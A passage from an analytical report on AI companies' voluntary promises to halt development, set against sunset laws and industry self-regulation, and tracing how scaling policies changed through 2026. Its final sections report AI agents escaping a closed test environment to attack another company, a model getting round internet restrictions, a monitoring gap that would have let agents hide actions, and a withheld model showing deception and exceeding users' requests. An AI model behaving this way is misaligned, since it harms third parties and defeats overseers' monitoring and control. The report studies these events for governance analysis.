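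Collection did not stop. A court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and by law such approvals last until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators had asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

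By November the intelligence chiefs were asking Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the restoration to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted the law restored before newly elected members arrived.

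Organized support from those who benefit explains much of why some of these laws were renewed and others lapsed. The intelligence agencies use Section 702 every day, and the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily briefing relies on it. The agencies can warn legislators of attacks that might follow a lapse, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. The independent counsel statute had no such supporters, and the people it threatened decided whether to renew it. Gun control groups fought for the assault weapons ban, but a stronger organization opposed them.

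This explanation does not fully account for the surveillance powers, which lapsed in 2020 and 2026 because enough politicians distrusted the people who would use them, even though the government wanted to keep at least most of them. Four well-known laws are also too few to distinguish a lobby's influence from chance events in a particular year.

The two laws that ended for good in 1999 and 2004 imposed restraints, whereas the surveillance laws granted powers. The effect of an end date on AI companies likewise depends on what expires. Legislative deadlock frees companies from a safety rule that expires by default. It stops them from training if their licence to train expires by default, but each company then has as strong a reason to lobby for renewal as the intelligence agencies do.

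### The chemical industry's pledge

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded by launching a programme called Responsible Care in the United States in 1989. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. At first no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel members for ignoring them.

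King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, about 1,500 firms in total, between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

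In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The trade association replied that it had since modernized the programme and added outside verification to part of it.

Because firms chose whether to join, simply comparing members' emissions with other firms' can mislead. Companies might join because they expect their pollution to cause trouble, for instance when they are about to expand production. Their emissions would then grow relative to other firms' even if the programme helped. Conversely, if the companies that joined already had good managers and plans to cut pollution, the comparison would credit the programme with cuts that would have happened anyway.

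Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a plant is in the programme but should not otherwise affect its pollution. One source of these factors was the company's other plants. A company with several notorious factories has more reason to join, and its membership also covers its other plants. Two similar plants can therefore differ in membership for reasons that have little to do with either plant.

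They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of that decline. The estimate assumes that a company's other plants affect a given plant's pollution only through membership. This assumption might fail if, for example, a company moves dirty production from one plant to another.

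The same researchers found the opposite result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. The results probably differ because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. A shared safety code therefore helps a company prevent accidents it already wants to avoid. By this reasoning, an AI company would more readily keep a promise to prevent embarrassing product failures than a promise to give up a valuable model because of a risk to everyone else.

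Researchers still disagree about how well voluntary programmes work in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some find them quite effective and others find them useless or harmful, and note that the American evidence came mostly from the 1990s.

### Outside audits and expulsion

A pledge without penalties attracts firms that want the reputation more than the obligations. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this adverse selection. He also discusses free riding, in which a firm benefits from the industry's better reputation without joining. Nash studied American trade associations' codes and found that the codes appeared in industries the public already distrusted, where a better reputation was most valuable.

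The threat of expulsion can change who joins a programme. In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four American trade associations' programmes and concluded that explicit sanctions helped to avoid adverse selection. Their best example was the forest industry's programme, which had expelled companies that did not comply. However, expelling the worst members improves the average among those that remain even if no company changes its behaviour, and the expelled companies carry on outside the programme. Expulsion would do little about an AI company that broke a pledge to halt, unless customers or governments then refused to deal with it.

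Outside checks are the other common remedy. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful programmes usually have impartial evaluation as well as pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes how Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all members in 2005. The rule covered every member at once, so there were no uncertified members left for comparison.

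The clearest evidence on auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Industrial plants there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

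Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much pollution varies between plants). Both groups had outside auditors, so the improvement came from changing how the auditors got the work and who paid them. The regulator could also fine or close plants, so accurate reports had consequences. Even if people call it independent, an evaluator that an AI company selects and pays is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old rules.

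### From licensing boards to dangerous projects

The state figures measure how often a programme ends when the default favours stopping but the people in charge are free to continue. They don't imply that a promise to halt has a 10% or 20% chance of being kept, because a sunset law only obliges a legislature to decide again, and renewing an agency breaks no promise. The figures also cover hundreds of ordinary programmes and hardly any dangerous ones. In 2002, for example, Maryland's reviewers considered who should supervise electrologists, who remove unwanted hair.

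A project's danger could raise or lower the rate. Legislators may renew a harmless board because nobody cares enough to close it, whereas a project that might kill people attracts attention. But dangerous projects can be worth far more to their owners than a licensing board is to anyone, and their defenders can argue that stopping would be dangerous too, as the intelligence agencies do.

The Responsible Care studies have a similar gap, because the programme asked companies to run their plants more carefully, not to close them, so no firm in the data had to choose between its pledge and its business. If firms pollute more than they promised when a pledge asks this little, there is little reason to expect them to keep a more expensive one. The 69% reduction in accidents is more encouraging, and a great success across thousands of plants, but it still leaves almost a third of the accidents,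 so a similar reduction would not be enough for a pledge meant to prevent a single catastrophe.

After Bhopal, Congress passed a law in 1986 that made plants report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had signed a pledge. Researchers could not have measured the pledge's effects from the members' own announcements. To calculate how often AI companies keep promises to halt, they would need comparable records of training runs from companies that made such promises and companies that did not.

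## What AI companies promised about halting, and how the promises changed

Several AI companies have promised to stop building a model if it becomes too dangerous, whereas no company that joined Responsible Care promised to close a plant. The AI companies published their promises and later revised them, so outsiders can follow how the wording changed as the models improved. Anthropic made the first such promise in 2023 and withdrew it in 2026. OpenAI still promises to halt in some circumstances, but has given itself more freedom to respond to rivals.

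### Anthropic's first promise

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to take the precautions the policy required. The policy was modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each higher level. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

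Under one part of this trigger, a model would count as ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to copying itself. Anthropic set no numerical threshold for misuse, and it acknowledged that testing whether a model could help with biological weapons was difficult and that experts disagreed about the threats. To avoid passing a threshold without noticing, it planned to test models at least every three months and to keep a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

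Anthropic judged for itself whether a model had reached a level. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

The escape clause was narrow at first. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the original wording, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was "a clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI could help prevent it. A rival that was merely ahead or careless did not qualify. Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

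### Two years of amendments

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four shortfalls. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal. The revised policy allowed six months between full rounds of testing and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests, and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

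Other changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made the promise stricter. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. But a model's ability to copy itself now led only to more testing, and Anthropic could use temporary measures to reduce the risk if the required safeguards were not ready.

The escape clause also became much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then urge the American government to regulate. The clause no longer required the other developer to be malicious or a catastrophe to be imminent.

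In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. On 14 May it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That may be right, but a standard does little to constrain a company that can relax it days before having to meet it. The two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for new rules would have prevented this.

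The release of Opus 4 is also the best evidence that the policy worked. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but could not rule this out, so the company applied the stricter safeguards as it had promised and did not have to pause. Anthropic later wrote that the policy had pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and that it had met the standard without an unreasonable burden.

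### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. If that risk was still critical, OpenAI would have to stop all development except work to make the model safer. OpenAI's leaders made these decisions with advice from an internal safety group, and the board could overrule them.

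The April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the list and reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical. The duty to halt now applied to a model with Critical abilities until OpenAI had specified the safeguards the model needed. A new clause allowed OpenAI to reduce its own requirements if another developer released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to conclude that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

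These conditions make the clause stricter than Anthropic's 2024 version in one respect, because OpenAI promised to announce any change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. A company can also easily conclude that one more dangerous model adds little risk when a similar one is already available. If several companies reason this way, each can be right that its own model adds little risk while the total risk keeps growing.

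Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 was looser from the start. If a model approached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or release on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. This gave the company an alternative to stopping, though more precise tests may be a sensible response to an uncertain warning. The February 2025 revision added that Google DeepMind's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

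Meta's framework, also from February 2025, called for development to stop if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" works as an escape clause, because the condition is not met if a rival's model could enable the same attack. Under Microsoft's simpler framework from the same month, if the company found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, it would pause development and release until it could.

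### What the Seoul signatories left to themselves

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 has no exception based on what rivals do, unlike several of the later company frameworks. But each company judges for itself whether a model would exceed the limits it has set. Under the pledge, companies should take advice from governments where appropriate, but governments have no veto.

A company can therefore keep the Seoul pledge by raising its limits. For example, a company that had promised not to build a model able to replace a junior researcher could decide that only a model able to replace the whole research staff would be intolerable, and continue without breaking the pledge. The Seoul text has not changed since 2024, but what it requires of a signatory changes whenever that signatory revises its own framework.

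### Anthropic withdraws the pause

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to one of its own thresholds, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Under the policy, crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing dangerous goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which covered some of the same issues.

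Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and the promise to pause. Anthropic gave four reasons. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it could not use them to persuade others to act. If its own staff were unsure whether a model was dangerous, they had little chance of convincing a government or a competitor.

The second reason for withdrawing the promise was competition. Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It was withdrawing the promise because it expected to want to break it, as Kydland and Prescott's model predicts a forward-looking planner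 will do if nothing binds it.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Its last reason was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards required at the highest levels. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

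### What took the place of the pause

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. At higher levels, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot commit to doing this alone.

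Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. These are "not hard commitments", but the company promised to report on its progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards by 6 October, almost three months early. The system was meant to match the combined efforts of the outside hackers to whom Anthropic offers rewards. The company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). These goals are easier to check than the old promise, but none of them requires Anthropic to give up a model.

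Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe its efforts to obtain regulation. The *Risk Report* (2026) published in August breaks its argument about dangerous model behaviour into numbered claims and lists ways they could be wrong, such as models recognizing that they are being tested more often than the company believes.

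In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model, one that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until it can too.

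In the first situation, Anthropic would lose little by stopping because nobody is close behind. In the second, it would be the least careful company in the group. Anthropic promises nothing in the appendix if rivals are both close and careless, because it thinks pausing alone would not make the world safer then. This reasoning depends on whether Anthropic really is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and each of those companies can make the same argument about itself.

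### Whether the old promise was binding

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was firmer than it was. In an October 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the original policy, argued that such policies were a better route to a pause than a general call for one, because they specified what would trigger it and what would allow work to resume. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, Anthropic still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the escape clause was in a footnote.

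On the critics' reading, Anthropic benefited from the promise for more than two years and withdrew it when keeping it might start to hurt the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for one responsible practice or another, though he does not say how many had the promise to pause in mind. Anyone who, because of that promise, took a job at Anthropic or decided that regulation could wait did so on terms that later changed.

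Anthropic can reply that it never hid the possibility of change. It described the first policy as a set of commitments that would evolve, and the escape clause was public. It followed its own amendment procedure, explained its reasons, and kept every safeguard it already had in place. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, openly said that its biggest change was ending the implied promise to pause. Anthropic can also argue that keeping the wording while intending to use the escape clause would have misled people more.

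Writing for the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, but speaking for themselves, Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and say so. They preferred the last because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow.

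They still saw drawbacks to the change. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a convincing signal of danger. A report that admits an unacceptable risk but defends the release will attract much less attention. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They suggested further promises that Anthropic could keep on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. But they were less worried than others about losing the promise to pause, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it.

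That doubt matters as much as the rewrite, because if informed observers already expected Anthropic not to pause, the promise had little credibility to lose. Others had believed the promise, and for them the new version was a real loss of protection.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold met. This is the same incentive that discouraged testing in the earlier calculation. But a declaration without serious consequences also protects nobody unless someone else acts on the information.

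### The text now in force, and a threshold declared met

Anthropic amended the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover. This wording leaves Anthropic free to consider a pause and decide against it. Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Later that month, Anthropic postponed a model's release by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company can still choose to delay a release without having promised to do so.

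Version 3.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, mainly adjusts the scope of the reports and an important threshold, the point at which AI greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic has redefined this threshold repeatedly.

| Version | When the threshold is met | What Anthropic promised to do then |
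|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically speeds up progress | Tighten security and make a strong case about the risk of models pursuing dangerous goals |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–24 progress into one | Pursue its own safety goals and report on them |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress | As in 3.0 |
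| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but a steady or slowing pace does not count, even if it would be much slower without AI | As in 3.0 |

Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years of gains into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to achieve that.

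The July change has a reasonable explanation. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway progress, and a steady pace may just mean AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. But the change means AI could be doing a large part of the research without meeting the threshold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's policy page.

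The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking it had not.

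The declaration fits Anthropic's claim that a company will more readily admit to crossing a threshold when doing so commits it to less, since Anthropic declared the threshold met while its own evidence was still mixed. But this is only one case, and the models had improved a great deal since February, which could also explain the declaration. Securities law gives a company another reason to be candid, because investors can sue over misleading statements.

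The 2024 policy would have required Anthropic to give the public a strong argument about the risks of its models. The current policy requires it to pursue its plans for better security and monitoring, and to get an outside review if it heavily redacts its reports. It has to delay development only if one of the two situations in the appendix applies. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

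### The five questions applied to the texts

Companies can write clearer triggers than the early ones, but a precise trigger can be met too late. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, one sign of Critical ability in AI research is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, so the dangerous acceleration would already be months old when the trigger was met. The framework has an earlier alternative, an AI agent better than human research scientists, but people can disagree about whether a model fits that description. Anthropic avoids the delay by basing its triggers on what it expects to happen, but outsiders cannot check the forecasts this requires. METR reported that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some of them.

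Unclear wording has already caused a dispute over a promise to apply safeguards, which is a weaker commitment than a promise to halt. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model with High hacking ability without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous, but said it interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

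Each company keeps the power to reverse its own halt. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether to continue with a model, and they propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust, whose advice it can reject. An amendment can take effect on the day the company publishes it. Anthropic put nine versions of the policy into force in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Such frequent revision makes each version weak evidence of what the company will do a year later, though it is understandable when the technology changes so quickly.

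A company that breaks or withdraws a promise mainly loses trust, though Californian law also allows modest fines. Anthropic's rewrite is a rough test of this penalty. Williams and Freund report that some people lost confidence in its commitments, but this loss of trust did not prevent the change. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of the first one, so companies do pay attention to what others promise, which can also lead them to weaken their own promises when another company does.

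Outsiders can see more than they could in 2023. Anthropic's staff can report violations anonymously, and a third party checks each year whether the company has followed its procedures. Reviewers of its Risk Reports must have no financial interest in the company, and should not depend entirely on it or similar companies for their income. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this last rule is important, but Anthropic still selects the reviewers, and their only power is to publish criticism. Anthropic shares the full reports with at least 200 employees, whereas earlier versions of the new policy promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

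Competition has changed the texts more than any other factor. In 2023 Anthropic's only exception was for an extreme emergency, and OpenAI had no comparable clause. By the middle of 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all made at least some of their safeguards depend on what others did. These clauses can only relax a company's obligations, and they do so when a rival is careless. The two situations in Anthropic's 2026 appendix work partly the other way, because a rival's good conduct can oblige Anthropic to delay, as in a conditional commitment. But Anthropic so far has no partner bound by the same terms, and it has to judge its rivals' safeguards largely from what they choose to publish.

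### Scores for keeping voluntary promises

The most detailed study of whether AI companies keep their voluntary promises covers eight commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 and nine more companies signed later. None of the eight was a promise to halt, which would be harder to keep. The companies agreed, for instance, to let outsiders test their models, to protect model weights and to help people recognize AI-generated content.

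In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, using what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

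A company that scored zero on security could still protect its models well, because the researchers counted only public evidence and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. The scores therefore reflect disclosure as well as conduct. But whether security is weak or just undisclosed may not matter much to a government deciding whether to trust a company, because it often has little other evidence.

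Other scores measure the quality of the companies' plans. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve safety frameworks a median score of 18% and the best one 35%. A company that combined the strongest parts of all twelve would have scored only 52%. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute's position may have influenced its choice of questions, but Stelling and colleagues gave similarly low scores using a different method.

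Even simple disputes over compliance with the Seoul commitments have been hard to settle. In August 2025 sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its promise of transparency, because it had released the Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March but did not publish details of its safety tests until weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for such reports and named nobody to decide the dispute.

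None of these studies could score a promise to halt, because when the researchers collected their data, no company had declared that one of its models had reached a level that required a halt.

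## What AI companies did when they halted training or releases in 2026

OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for hacking ability on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later. It had already halted some training because of a breach, and it halted training again before the end of September. Anthropic delayed work on its next model in November. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

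| What stopped | What set it off | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its latest models, late July | Its agents attacked another company | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Parts of OpenAI's work on Astra, 7 August | Tests could not rule out a Critical rating | Until each activity met new security rules |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, September | An agent got round limits on internet access | Eleven days at most, until 1 October |
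| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Poor results in safety tests | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January |

### The July attack and the first halt

In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a closed test environment. Hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, shut it down and paused training later that month.

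OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made the details public on 18 August. The pause had lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI had also stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed these runs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued.

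Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said at the time that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. A few small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

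These were all suspensions, with one possible exception. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named, played a key role in the attack and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. That is closer to abandonment, although OpenAI could switch the model back on as long as it keeps the weights.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Its only published figure was for monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also stopped some of its work while its closest rival, Anthropic, carried on. Days before the halt, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

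However, OpenAI had strong reasons to stop. Its agents had just broken into another company, and a second attack could have been worse for it than losing two weeks of training. It also knew roughly what to repair. It concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the July attack, but it had not been monitoring all of its research. OpenAI needed only weeks to extend its existing protections and resume training. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a model safe if the necessary safeguards had not yet been invented.

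OpenAI's repairs included a small commitment to stop. Automated monitors now check what models do during training and testing, and alert the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule sets a clear time limit and makes pausing the default when the teams are uncertain. It also applies before anyone has to weigh the future of a whole model, so following it requires little sacrifice. But the people who follow the rule work for OpenAI, and the company can change it.

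### A second escape after three weeks

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn notes that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its new safeguards in August. The breach did far less harm than the July attack, but it showed that OpenAI had resumed training before its test environments were secure.

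OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September and said it was pausing training of its most capable models. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that it had stopped all "inference" for those models, meaning that it had stopped running them. OpenAI would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and made further attempts to break its own defences. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company also expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

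The halt ended within a week of the announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI tightened its security, barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in widely used software. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its defences and resumed training on 1 October.

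This test is stronger evidence than a written assurance because the agents were looking for ways out, but it cannot show that none remain. OpenAI had also tested its environments before restarting in August. OpenAI itself set the condition for resuming, ran the test and decided that it had passed.

### What outsiders could see

The public learned of these halts late. OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it had ended. It disclosed the 28 August restart four days later, but did not announce the 1 October restart until 23 October. For those three weeks, a rival or regulator relying on OpenAI's last public statement could have believed that the company's most advanced training was still suspended. A rival that had promised to hold back for as long as OpenAI did would not have known when its own obligation ended.

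Outsiders were better at noticing breaches than at confirming halts, because a breach can leave traces on other people's computers, while a suspended training run does not. Transluce, an independent research group, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. It also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into an American government website. OpenAI had not confirmed either attempt when Kahn and Condon wrote.

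Two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and reported on it in October. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The review was useful because it tested the monitoring that OpenAI's case for training partly relies on, but the reviewers had no power to keep training suspended until they were satisfied.

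### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, while training was still suspended, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model. The model also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

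*GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes Jain telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra, which it was meant to replace, on tests of how well it follows human wishes. It would also sometimes use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its best-behaved model so far. Good results for one version are therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the same company trains both within months.

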